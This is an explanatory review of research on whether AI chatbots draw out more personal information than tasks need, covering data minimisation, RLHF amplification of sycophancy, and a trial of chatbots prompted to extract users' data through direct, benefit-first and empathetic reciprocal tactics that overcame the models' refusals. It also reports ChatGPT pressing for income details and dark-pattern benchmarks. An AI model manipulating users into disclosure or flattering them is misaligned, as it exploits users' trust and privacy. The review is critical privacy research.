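# Do capable AI models nudge users to disclose more than a task needs?

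## What counts as asking for more than a task needs?

*Over-collection* happens when an AI assistant obtains, by any route, personal information that the task does not need. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and increasingly act for their users by searching the web, reading files or filling in forms. Many requests to them include some personal information. The assistants run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to continue the text they are given. Researchers want to know whether assistants over-collect without being instructed to, whether training for helpfulness teaches them to do it, and whether more capable models do it more.

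Over-collection is fairly easy to spot on a web form because anyone can read the list of fields. In a conversation, the assistant composes its questions as it goes, and each can look reasonable in context. Deciding whether it asked for too much therefore requires first judging what the task needed.

### One tax refund, several tasks

Suppose a user writes that a tax refund has not arrived. To check the refund's status on the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) online tracker, a taxpayer must enter a Social Security number or individual taxpayer number, a filing status (such as single or married filing jointly) and the exact refund amount in whole dollars, according to the IRS's *About Where's My Refund?* page.

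An assistant that only explains how tracking works needs none of these, since the user will type them into the IRS's own page. Knowing how the user filed could help, because the tracker shows a current-year return within 24 hours of electronic filing, a prior-year electronic return after three or four days, and a paper return after four weeks. But the assistant could give all three waiting times without asking, so the filing method is optional.

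Now suppose the user wants to know whether to worry. Two weeks with nothing on the tracker is normal for a paper return but odd for an electronic one, so the assistant would have to guess without knowing how and when the user filed. Those details have become necessary because the user wants a more definite answer.

The information a task needs also changes with its purpose. The interview on the IRS's *Does my child/dependent qualify for the child tax credit* page requires a filing status, whether the taxpayer can claim the person as a dependent, and that person's date of birth.

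| Detail | Explain refund tracking | Look the refund up for the user | Check the child tax credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| How and when the user filed | Optional | Optional | Not needed |
| Social Security or taxpayer number | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Filing status | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Exact refund amount | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Child's date of birth | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
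| Why the user needs the money | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

*Necessary information* means details without which the result would be wrong or clearly worse for the user's stated purpose. The definition says "clearly" because a developer could defend almost any question on the ground that the answer would tailor the reply a little better. Optional details therefore count as more than the task needs, though asking for one does less harm when the user can see that skipping the question makes little difference. People will still disagree about how much worse a result must be to count as clearly worse, so formal tests of necessity have to set that threshold in advance.

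A tool can collect a narrow set of information and still give fairly complicated answers. In the IRS's *Interactive Tax Assistant*, taxpayers choose one topic at a time and enter basic information about it, which the IRS promises to use only to answer the question. But the tool's designers knew the list of topics beforehand, an advantage that chatbots lack.

### How details reach an assistant

*Elicitation* is anything an assistant says that leads users to reveal something about themselves. The most familiar kind is an open question. Suppose a user asks about a refund and the assistant first invites them to describe their whole financial situation. This sets no limit on the reply, so the user has to guess which details matter.

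A *clarifying question* is narrower. The assistant asks it before answering, to settle what the user wants or to get a missing fact, such as whether they filed on paper or online. Such questions are often right to ask, but they can still request more than the task needs, as "are you married?" does when marital status wouldn't change the answer.

In a request for confirmation, the assistant states a guess and the user only has to agree. If it asks whether the user files jointly with her husband, a "yes" tells it that she is married, how she files and her spouse's sex. A *presupposition* takes a personal fact for granted without asking about it ("since you're raising the children on one income…"), and the user can confirm it, correct it or let it stand. Letting it stand is weaker evidence that the fact is true than a "yes", but it is still evidence, and a researcher who counts only questions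 will miss it. An assistant that remembers earlier chats has more material for presuppositions.

Users also respond to how an assistant treats what they have already said. If someone mentions a divorce in passing and the next reply is longer, kinder and more specific than the ones before, that person has a reason to mention more. No message in the exchange contains an improper question, so a researcher can detect the effect only by comparing replies with and without the disclosure.

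Finally, an assistant can look up a user's information itself. An *agent* is an assistant that acts through software tools, such as a connection to an email account. To answer the refund question, it could search for the one message that confirms the filing date, or it could open the full tax return, which lists Social Security numbers, dependants and medical deductions. *Over-acquisition* is over-collection by an agent through its own tool calls, without asking the user. The user may never learn that it happened.

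### Necessary and appropriate are different tests

Article 5(1)(c) of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing, a rule called *data minimization*. "Adequate" sets a minimum, so an organisation that gathers too little data to do the job properly also falls short. Article 5(1)(b), on *purpose limitation*, requires those purposes to be specified, explicit and legitimate, and bars later uses that conflict with them. Minimization depends heavily on that clause, because a company that could state its purpose as "improving our services" could claim that nearly all data was necessary.

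A court may read "necessary" strictly, as a dispute over train tickets shows. The French ticket seller SNCF Connect made online customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". An association called Mousse complained, and in 2021 the French data protection authority found nothing wrong. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed, according to its press release *GDPR and rail transport* (2025). Processing is necessary for a contract only if it is "objectively indispensable" to performing it, and a railway can address its passengers in generic terms. The company could rely on its legitimate interests only under further conditions, including having told customers what the interest was. An assistant that asks for a user's gender to sound more personal could also use generic terms, which would be less intrusive. "Indispensable" is a stricter standard than "clearly worse without it",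 so asking for a detail that plainly improves an answer might still fail in court.

Minimization limits how much information an organisation takes, but it doesn't settle whether a given detail belongs with the party that receives it. The theory of *contextual integrity* addresses this question. It holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) tied privacy to the norms of specific contexts, which govern both gathering and distributing information. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) described those norms by five parameters: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the "transmission principle", the condition under which it is passed on, such as consent,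 confidence or legal duty. A change in any of the five may turn a proper flow into a violation.

Nissenbaum explicitly refuses to equate privacy with minimal data. On this account, taxpayers who report their earnings to the IRS give up no privacy, because the flow is appropriate. If they give the same figure to a chatbot, both the recipient and the transmission principle change. Whether a task needs a piece of information is therefore a separate question from whether sharing it is appropriate. An agent needs a Social Security number to look up a refund, but the norms of tax administration don't obviously permit a copy in a chat log. A user who volunteers the story of a divorce shares something the refund lookup doesn't need, but may not breach any norms.

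The theory gives less definite answers where norms are new. Nissenbaum presumes in favour of settled norms but concedes that many new practices have no clear precursor. For those, the analyst maps the flow of information, then weighs the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context. Someone who describes symptoms to a chatbot could be acting like a patient or like someone using a search engine, and the two comparisons lead to very different expectations.

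### Where the surplus goes

Nissenbaum's collaborator Anupam Datta has urged adding a sixth parameter, use. AI developers' practices are a good reason to add it, because the recipient is the same company whether it is answering a question or later training on the conversation.

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) analysed 28 privacy policies and related documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. All six developers appeared to train models on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is thinnest for Amazon, because its written policies did not mention the practice and the researchers relied on a notice in its chat window. Anthropic joined the others by moving from an opt-in to an opt-out system, which it announced that August. Only Microsoft described removing specific identifiers, such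 as names and phone numbers, from users' messages before training. Storage periods varied widely. Anthropic kept chats for five years, or thirty days if users had opted out of training. Google kept chats for eighteen months by default, but kept those read by human reviewers for three years. The policies show what companies reserve the right to do, which may be more than they actually do.

King and colleagues also explain why conversation increases the privacy risk. An HIV diagnosis is sensitive by itself, and a chat about it may also reveal that the infection came from intravenous drug use. Follow-up questions draw out that kind of context.

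Some chat platforms also pass what users type to other companies. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, created accounts on 42 platforms in May 2026, submitted test prompts and recorded the outgoing traffic. On 21 platforms, advertising or analytics companies received the title of the conversation, and on nine they received the user's prompt word for word. This usually happened because platforms generate a summary of the user's request and use it as the web page's title, which ordinary tracking scripts read. Health chatbots in the sample passed on a test prompt about anxiety and trouble sleeping.

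The recipient could often identify the user too. Of the 13 general-purpose platforms that leaked conversation content, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, and on eight of them a single company received both. Bekos and colleagues measured from one location in the eastern United States and accepted all tracking, so users who are elsewhere or who decline tracking may have less data sent to trackers. ChatGPT and Grok have since removed the trackers. The test prompts were opening requests rather than answers to an assistant's questions, but on some platforms a common tool, Microsoft Clarity, read the text box itself, so it would presumably capture answers too.

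### How approval becomes behaviour

Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, compared five chatbots in February 2026 and found that on at least two of them, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down silently overrides the user's opt-out from training for that entire conversation. Both these ratings and continued chats are *user-feedback signals*, reactions from real users that developers can use to judge or train a model.

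Developers turn approval into behaviour mainly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model towards replies that people are predicted to prefer. People compare two replies to the same prompt and pick one. Since nobody could rate every reply by hand, developers then build a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how people would rate a reply. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard construction: a language model modified to output a single score, which training pushes up for chosen replies and down for rejected ones. The scores relate to choices through the Bradley–Terry formula,

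$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}},$$

where $x$ is the prompt with any earlier conversation, $y$ and $y'$ are the two replies, and $r$ is the score. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that people should pick the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time.

The assistant then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for straying far from the starting model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the ideal result of this process, in which each reply's original probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$, where $\beta$ represents how hard the developer optimizes. Suppose 20% of a model's replies to some prompt share a habit, and the reward model scores all of them one point above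 the rest. At $\beta = 1$ the share rises to about 40%, and at $\beta = 2$ to about 65%. A mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the model. A habit wholly absent from the starting model stays absent, because multiplying a probability of zero still gives zero.

Shapira and colleagues apply this to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. They study a narrow form, agreement with a user's false belief. If raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the reward model can learn that preference, and optimization then amplifies it. In their experiments, reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried.

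OpenAI met the problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the likely contributors. The company's automated test results had looked good, and trial users had liked the model. Because several changes went out together, we can't tell from this episode how much the clicks contributed.

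The same mathematics holds for any trait that raters favour, but it doesn't establish whether they favour replies that draw out personal details. That may depend on what developers score. A *multi-turn reward* scores a whole conversation or its later turns, so a question can raise the score by improving an answer three messages later. A *curiosity reward* gives the model a bonus for improving its estimate of who the user is.

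### Three claims that need separate evidence

An experimenter can test whether a model is able to draw out personal details by instructing it to do so, having people talk to it, and counting the details they reveal. A positive result matters for misuse, since any business that deploys a chatbot can write such instructions, but it doesn't show how the model behaves without them.

To show that an assistant asks for too much information by default, a researcher needs to give it ordinary tasks, without instructions to gather information, and decide what information each task needs before anyone reads the replies. This is harder to test in commercial products because their operators usually add hidden instructions, and an assistant that seems to be asking for extra information unprompted may be following them.

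The claim that training caused the default is the hardest to establish. Language models learn from text that includes intake forms, customer-service scripts and advice columns, and a model could learn to ask personal questions from these without being rewarded for it. The cleanest evidence comes from comparing the same model before and after preference training, or copies whose training differs only in the reward. A rise in over-collection from one generation of assistants to the next would not establish the claim, because successive products also differ in size, training data, memory and access to tools.

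## How much more do people reveal when a chatbot asks?

People reveal far more about themselves to a chatbot instructed to collect personal information than to the same chatbot without those instructions. The best evidence is a randomized trial with 502 participants, reported in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025). The trial bears on the first of the three claims, that a model can draw out personal details when told to.

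### Twelve chatbots

Zhan and colleagues built twelve chatbots by combining three language models with four *system prompts*, the hidden instructions that an operator gives a model before the user types anything. Two of the models came from Meta's Llama 3 family and had 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). The third was a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. The researchers ran all three on their university's computers, which kept participants' details away from outside companies.

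The *unmodified* chatbot, the baseline, had only a default prompt to chat with the user. The *direct* chatbot had instructions to ask openly for personal information in every exchange. The *user-benefit* chatbot had to help first, for instance by suggesting books, and then ask. This strategy rests on earlier findings that people will trade some privacy for something useful. The *reciprocal* chatbot also helped and asked, but it had to respond to what users said with sympathy and short stories about other people's similar experiences. It also assured them that it would not judge them and that the conversation was confidential.

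The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each was randomly assigned one of twelve chatbots and chatted with it about any topic they liked. Between 40 and 45 people used each chatbot. The researchers told participants beforehand only that they wanted to understand people's experience of the chatbot, and explained the real purpose afterwards. A program then counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories that ranged from names to credit card numbers. One researcher also coded 60 of the conversations by hand, and the results closely matched the program's.

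The program counted every personal detail, including those the user's request called for, so the trial measured total disclosure rather than over-collection alone.

### More details or truer ones

All three kinds of instructed chatbot collected significantly more personal information than the unmodified ones, which mostly collected close to none. People revealed "up to 12.5 times more" to the instructed chatbots, according to *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), a press statement from King's College London, where most of the researchers worked. But because the baseline is so close to zero, a few extra details in the unmodified conversations would change that ratio a lot.

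| Chatbot | Instruction | Personal details collected | Verified cases of false details (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Chat with the user | Fewest, mostly near zero | 3 |
| Direct | Ask openly in every exchange | Most, level with user-benefit | 16 |
| User-benefit | Help first, then ask | Most, level with direct | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Help, respond with empathy, and ask | Fewer than direct and user-benefit, more than unmodified | 4 |

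The researchers had expected the user-benefit chatbot to collect the most information, but it collected no more than the direct one. In practice the two behaved alike. In 54% of the direct conversations, the chatbot helped before it asked, although nobody had told it to.

The last column of the table comes from a check on honesty. After the chat, a survey asked participants whether they had given false information. The researchers took a sample of those who said yes and compared their answers in the chat, such as age or country, with the records that Prolific already held. They confirmed 40 cases of false details, 33 from people who had used a direct or user-benefit chatbot. Some participants lied openly, including one who gave a name and added that it was fictitious for safety reasons. The low number for the unmodified chatbots means little, because their users revealed almost nothing and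 so had few chances to lie. Users of the reciprocal chatbots revealed plenty, so their low number is more informative.

Zhan and colleagues call reciprocity the most effective strategy because it obtained mostly truthful information without making people wary, even though it collected fewer details than the other two. Their program counted false details along with true ones, so the totals for the direct and user-benefit chatbots are somewhat inflated. We can't tell from the published comparison which strategy collected the most true details.

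In the survey, people also rated the direct and user-benefit chatbots as riskier for their privacy than the reciprocal ones, and were more likely to think the first two kinds had asked for too much. The reciprocal chatbots' ratings for trust, and for whether their questions were relevant and justified, did not differ significantly from those of the unmodified chatbots, which had hardly asked anything.

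### Why reciprocity put people at ease

The three instructed versions asked for personal data about equally often, so the frequency of the questions can't explain the difference. The content and timing of the questions seem to have mattered more. One participant told a user-benefit chatbot that they were thinking of changing jobs and felt confused. The chatbot asked why, and the participant described awkward colleagues and low pay. It then asked for their name and age. The participant had expected questions about their skills, and eventually had to repeat the original request.

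That participant was right by the definition of necessary information used here, because career advice depends heavily on a person's skills and hardly at all on their name. Reciprocal chatbots tended to ask follow-up questions about the problem the user had raised. These questions feel natural, and users will struggle to notice when they go beyond what the advice requires.

The idea that people open up to a machine that seems to open up first long predates today's chatbots. Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, tested how a computer could get consumers to reveal intimate information, and found that reciprocity and the sequence of the exchange both made a difference. A second experiment provided evidence that such exchanges also affect how consumers behave in later interactions.

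Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues tested the idea with chatbots in a 2020 experiment, which Lee (2021) includes in the dissertation *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change*. They compared chatbots that talked about their own supposed life and feelings a lot, a little or not at all. When the chatbot disclosed more, participants disclosed more deeply, and the effect lasted throughout the study. They also enjoyed the conversations more and felt closer to the chatbot. In the next phase, the chatbot introduced a mental health professional, and participants shared their answers with that person. Their disclosures to the chatbot stayed as deep as before. That could be useful in a clinic, but it also means that people may not become more guarded when someone else later sees their answers.

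Sharing feelings may prompt more disclosure in return than sharing facts or thoughts. *Dialoging Resonance* (2021), a study of recommendation chatbots, cites earlier work on online forums in which people matched each other's disclosures of all three, and matched feelings most closely.

Unlike its predecessors, Zhan's reciprocal chatbot told stories about other people. It also combined several features, and the trial can't separate their effects. The assurance of confidentiality alone might explain part of the low perceived risk, because it directly addressed the worry that the survey later measured. The stories may have contributed least, since a few participants found them inauthentic or unnecessary, whereas nobody complained about the supportive tone.

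Interviews by Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors*, suggest that people can confide in a chatbot without forgetting that it is a machine. Almost all of the 21 interviewees regarded a chatbot's empathy as a programmed imitation, and most thought that it could not really care about them. They still told it highly sensitive things, because it seemed to understand their situation and gave useful help. They mentioned insightful follow-up questions as one sign of understanding. If that is typical, a good question both collects information and makes people more comfortable sharing more. The researchers interviewed only people who had already felt empathy from a chatbot, so the interviews don't show how common this is.

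In a second experiment, with 84 people, *Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also found that chatbots instructed to elicit private information could obtain more of it while users saw them as empathetic. The literature review in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that empathetic replies and human-like cues increase disclosure even among users who are otherwise privacy-conscious.

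### A chatbot against a web form

Companies have long collected personal details with forms, so Zhan and colleagues also tested one. They showed 50 new participants an optional form and said it would make an upcoming chat more personal. The form had fields for details such as age, income and religion, and ended with an open question about anything else that might help. Participants could skip the whole form with one click.

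Only 12 of the 50 people given the form disclosed anything. Three completed every field, and all three gave false information, as did a fourth who filled in part of the form. The researchers chose two chatbot groups for comparison, both using the 70-billion-parameter model. In those groups, 39 of 40 people disclosed something to the user-benefit version and 40 of 43 did so to the reciprocal version.

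People also gave fuller answers to the chatbots than to the form. The form's open question got three replies, one of which was "I like country music". When one participant asked a reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice, it asked how the couple had met and whether the wedding was soon. The participant's reply covered their age when they met, the family's plans for August and a mother who still opposed the match, very little of which is needed to recommend a honeymoon.

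The gap is very large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of asking in conversation. The form group joined separately, so participants weren't randomly assigned to a form or a chatbot. The researchers also chose the two chatbot groups because they had been the most successful at eliciting information. And the form group was asked for everything at once, before getting any help, while the chatbot groups could inadvertently reveal details throughout a conversation. A fairer test might use a chatbot and a form to ask the same questions at the same points in a task.

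Zhan and colleagues compare response rates that measure different things. Participants answered 84% of the personal questions from the user-benefit chatbot and 88% of those from the reciprocal one, while 6% of form users completed every field. The first two figures are shares of questions and the third is a share of people, so someone who answered 13 of the form's 15 questions would not count toward the 6%.

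### The largest model collected the most

The 70-billion-parameter Llama collected significantly more personal information than both Mistral's model (p = 0.0005) and the smaller Llama, though the evidence for the second difference was weaker (p = 0.04). The two smaller models did not differ significantly from each other.

The conversations suggest two reasons. Mistral's model collected less partly because it followed its instructions less faithfully. It usually asked for personal data in the first two or three rounds, then drifted into just answering questions. The two Llama models followed their instructions about equally well, but the larger one often asked several questions in a single message. When one participant mentioned looking for work and playing video games, it asked a string of questions about both, and the participant replied, "Why do you ask so many questions?" The larger model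 also held more natural conversations and gave better advice, which may have encouraged people to continue.

Users were more likely to think that the largest model had asked for too much information, but they did not rate it as significantly riskier or less trustworthy.

This is the trial's only evidence on capability, and it is weak. Only the comparison between the two Llama models holds the model family constant, and two models can't establish a trend. Both also date from 2024 and are far less capable than current assistants. The result reflects how well a model follows an instruction to collect personal information, so it doesn't show whether more capable models collect more than they need without being told to.

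### What the trial leaves open

Without the special prompts, the models showed little sign of a tendency to over-collect. All three refused when the researchers plainly told them to ask users for personal information, and the trial's prompts had to overcome that refusal. In about 85% of the conversations without these prompts, the chatbot rarely asked for personal data. It asked more often in the rest, and the researchers did not assess whether those questions helped with the user's request.

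Assistants may still over-collect by default, because a model that refuses a blunt instruction to gather personal data might ask for an unnecessary detail while helping a user. Commercial assistants also use different models, with their own hidden prompts. Each participant had a single session, whereas ordinary use continues over weeks.

The trial gives stronger evidence about human susceptibility. Participants may have trusted a university's chatbot more than they would trust a stranger's, but that would apply to every group and so can't explain the differences between them. Many also behaved as if the risk were real, hiding details from the chatbot even though Prolific already had them on file. A prompt was enough to get these results, without long training or special equipment.

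### Do people reveal more as a conversation goes on?

If trust builds during a chat, disclosures should become more common towards the end. Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest study of this question, *Chatbot Confessions*. They analysed 100,342 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot had shared through public links, most of them from ChatGPT. They removed the chatbots' replies and used a language model to search the users' messages for private information. The model found some in 8,131 conversations, or about 8%. Location was the most common kind.

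Longer conversations were more likely to contain a private disclosure. The researchers split long ones into pieces of about 15,000 characters. Of the 2,036 conversations they split, 20% contained a disclosure, roughly two and a half times the rate for shorter ones. They report that the risk accelerates with length, with rates often above 30% for conversations of more than six pieces and frequently near or above 50% for those of more than twelve.

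But a longer conversation also has more room for a disclosure. Suppose that every piece has the same 8% chance of containing one, however late it comes. The chance of at least one disclosure in $n$ pieces is then

$$1-(1-0.08)^n,$$

which is 22% for three pieces, 39% for six and 63% for twelve. A typical long conversation had three or four pieces. Length alone could therefore produce rates at least as high as those in the study, without anyone becoming more trusting.

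The timing of disclosures is harder to explain away. The program found 1,182 disclosures in the long conversations. Mollaeefar and colleagues sorted them by where they fell among the user's messages, and 60% were in the last quarter. The first, second and third quarters contained 12.6%, 12.1% and 15.3%.

One explanation is that people open up to a chatbot as they become comfortable, as they do with other people. A chatbot that responds well to each disclosure could strengthen the effect. The researchers add that the structure of a task could produce the same pattern, with general background first and specifics later. The data arguably fit this second explanation better. Growing trust should produce a fairly steady rise, but disclosures stayed almost flat for the first three quarters of a conversation and then jumped. Someone who spends an hour drafting a complaint and adds a name and address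 at the end would produce such a jump.

A small number of users may also account for part of the jump. The 1,182 disclosures came from 407 conversations, and a person who pastes in a CV reveals many details at once. The researchers' statistical test treats each disclosure as independent, which makes the pattern look more certain than it is.

The program's detection was also imperfect. Three privacy experts reviewed 200 conversations. The program had caught 69% of those they judged to contain private information, and 17% of the conversations it flagged were false alarms. It was especially likely to flag harmless mentions of places, and marked about twice as many location disclosures as the experts did on average. People had also chosen to share these chats, so unshared chats may well contain more private information.

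The missing chatbot replies are the most important gap for judging over-collection. Without them, nobody can tell whether a user who gave an address near the end of a conversation volunteered it or was answering the chatbot's question.

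## Do ordinary assistants ask for unneeded details without being told to?

Ordinary assistants ask for personal details without being told to, but it isn't clear how often they ask for details they don't need. No academic audit appears to have counted these requests in health, finance or legal conversations and checked each one against what the task required. The unmodified chatbots in Zhan and colleagues' trial seldom asked for personal data, but they ran on models from 2024. The evidence on newer assistants comes from studies designed to measure something else and from one company's informal test.

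### Lawyers mostly wanted more questions

The strongest academic evidence concerns legal advice. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. They based the user's messages on 65 court cases about people who had turned to non-lawyers for help with problems such as immigration, foreclosure or an injury. They ran the models directly rather than through consumer apps, so the apps' hidden instructions did not affect their responses. Four attorneys reviewed ten conversations each.

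The attorneys' main complaint about the chatbots' questions was that there were too few. In car accident cases, for example, chatbots did not ask about neurological injuries, even though clients tend to mention only broken bones or whatever seems most serious to them. When homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, chatbots suggested steps such as filing for bankruptcy without first asking about their finances.

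The foreclosure case shows how hard it is for an outsider to judge over-collection. The attorney considered the homeowner's finances the most important thing to understand, because they determine whether there are alternatives to foreclosure. A layperson might well call questions about income and debts intrusive when the homeowner asked how to stop a sale.

In one of the reviewed conversations, an attorney objected to questions from an OpenAI model that had offered to fill out an immigration form. It asked when the user's permission to stay expired, whether they had overstayed a visa, and whether they had ever been arrested or removed from the country. Escher and colleagues then searched the other conversations by computer and found six more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, that asked whether the user or a relative had been deported. They don't report how often the models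 asked this.

Escher and colleagues say that some of the sensitive information chatbots request is unnecessary for legal advice. But the attorney they quote objects instead that a chatbot shouldn't offer to complete the form without clear protections for the answers. A past deportation can bar someone from legal status in the United States, so a human lawyer would have to ask about it too. Unlike a chatbot, though, the lawyer would have a duty of confidentiality. In terms of contextual integrity, the task needs the information, but the chatbot is the wrong recipient. The audit is therefore good evidence that recent models ask for highly sensitive facts unprompted, but weak evidence that they ask for more than the task needs.

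### Health studies count questions, not surplus

Some health researchers have counted requests for personal information, though without judging whether each was needed. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* recorded how often three older models asked for more clinical context when they interpreted hip X-rays. Gemini 1.5 Pro asked in 98% of its responses, and GPT-4o and Claude each asked in about 61%. But GPT-4o asked about three questions on average, while Gemini asked one. Judging by the published ranges, those averages seem to leave out responses with no questions. If so, GPT-4o asked the most questions overall, at about 1.9 per response, compared with 1.0 for Gemini and 0.8 for Claude.

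Typical questions were about the patient's diagnosis, pain and ability to walk. Children with cerebral palsy who can't walk are much more likely to develop hip problems, so a specialist would want to know whether the patient can walk. A high count of questions may just reflect good practice.

Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, followed 110 people who chatted with GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. The model had only a minimal system prompt, intended to bring out its default behaviour. It asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions each week, which doesn't fit the idea that assistants probe more deeply over time by default. But the model remembered earlier sessions, so it may have had less to ask.

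Replika, a companion app, consistently asked follow-up questions in conversations that its users donated. Its operator's instructions are unknown, so the underlying model may not do this by default. Chu and colleagues did not record which questions sought personal data. Like the attorneys, they worried about chatbots asking too few questions. They regard follow-up questions as useful friction, because a chatbot that stops asking them may go along with whatever a distressed user believes.

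### Surfshark's tax test

Surfshark's *Harvesting or helping?* (2026) is the most direct test of what happens when a user declines to share. Surfshark sells privacy products, including a virtual private network (VPN) that hides a user's real location, so it benefits when people worry about data collection.

On 12 March 2026, Surfshark tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok without signing in, using a VPN server in Australia. It started three conversations with each chatbot, using the prompts "tax return", "help me with my tax return" and "how can you help me with my tax return?". The tester was then to answer "yes" when the chatbot suggested an action and "no" when it asked for personal information.

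ChatGPT was the most persistent. It ended one reply by asking for the tester's job and approximate yearly income to estimate their refund. When the tester ignored this, it repeated the request and asked for more details. It then became more assertive, using phrases such as "Please reply with these" and giving an example answer to follow. When the tester said no, it stopped offering estimates.

Gemini also encouraged the user to share their numbers, but when the user declined, it gave them a "cheat sheet" for the Australian tax year so they could do the calculation themselves. Grok gave information about US tax returns and offered to tailor it if the user supplied details such as their country and type of income. The tester reached Grok's message limit after the fifth prompt, so they could not see whether it would have kept asking.

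This is weak evidence of over-collection. Surfshark used only the first run of each prompt, though it acknowledges that the same prompt can produce different replies. It gives examples rather than counts, and it did not test whether the task needed the details. It also says the tester ignored ChatGPT's early requests, so we can't tell how many of the repeated requests followed an explicit refusal. The companies' hidden instructions may have shaped the replies, and all three companies have since released newer models.

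Whether ChatGPT asked for too much also depends on who set the task. A refund estimate requires the user's income, but a user who types "tax return" has not asked for an estimate; ChatGPT proposed it. An assistant could justify almost any question by first offering a service that needs the answer. Gemini's cheat sheet shows that a chatbot can give a useful reply without the user's numbers.

Counting the assistants' questions would also miss their assumptions. ChatGPT opened some replies with "If you're in Australia", a guess based on the location of the VPN server. In a stronger example, Escher and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 Pro whether shouting "I resign" at a manager counts as a resignation, and the reply began by assuming that the user was in California, although the question had named no state. The answer may well depend on the state, so this assumption isn't necessarily over-collection.

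### Prolonging a chat is not the same as over-collecting

Assistants often end a reply with a question, and some of these questions only keep the conversation going. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots' Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* found that ChatGPT and Claude occasionally ended their answers this way. Claude, for example, asked, "Would you like more specific information about any of these side effects?" Answering would reveal little beyond an interest in side effects. Such a question can look much like one the task needs, or like a request for surplus personal data, but they differ in what happens if the user ignores them.

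| Type of question | Example | If the user ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for the task | "Did you file on paper or online?", to someone asking whether a late refund is a bad sign | The assistant has to guess, and may get it wrong |
| Prolongs the chat | "Would you like to know how refunds are calculated?" | The original answer is just as good, and the assistant learns almost nothing |
| Seeks surplus data | "What are you planning to spend the refund on?" | The original answer is just as good, but the assistant misses a personal fact |

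A single sentence can both extend a conversation and ask for personal data, as in ChatGPT's offer to estimate a refund if the user gave their job and income. An assistant can also do one without the other. If it demanded ten unneeded details in its first reply, it would over-collect without prolonging the conversation. An assistant that ended every answer by offering a quiz would waste the user's time but learn little about them.

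Prolonging a chat can still lead to disclosure. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 people in the United States who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Most had started with practical tasks such as schoolwork or planning and drifted towards talking about relationships and distress, often without noticing. The researchers attribute participants' continued reliance partly to design features such as constant availability, validating users by default and the lack of natural stopping points. They recruited only people who already used chatbots for support at least once a week, so the study can't show how common this drift is. It does suggest that people can tell a chatbot a lot of intimate information even if it never asks an improper question.

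### What benchmarks of manipulative behaviour cover

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test prompts, with rules for scoring the replies, used to compare models. Two benchmarks of manipulative behaviour don't show whether assistants ask for unneeded details, because neither has an item that isolates requests for personal data.

The earlier one is by Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*. It tests for *dark patterns*, design tricks that steer people into things they might not otherwise do. Its 660 prompts cover six categories:

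- **Brand bias:** favouring the developer's own products.
- **User retention:** fostering a sense of friendship with the user.
- **Sycophancy:** reinforcing the user's beliefs dishonestly.
- **Anthropomorphization:** presenting the chatbot as a person.
- **Harmful generation:** producing harmful content.
- **Sneaking:** changing the meaning of a text while summarizing or rephrasing it.

Kran and colleagues gave the prompts to 14 models and used three of them to judge the replies. They found dark patterns in 48% of conversations on average. User retention appeared in 77%, with rates ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. This category covers displays of friendship, so the 77% figure isn't evidence that chatbots press users for information. The researchers also wrote the prompts to provoke each behaviour, so the scores don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use.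 All the models are now well out of date.

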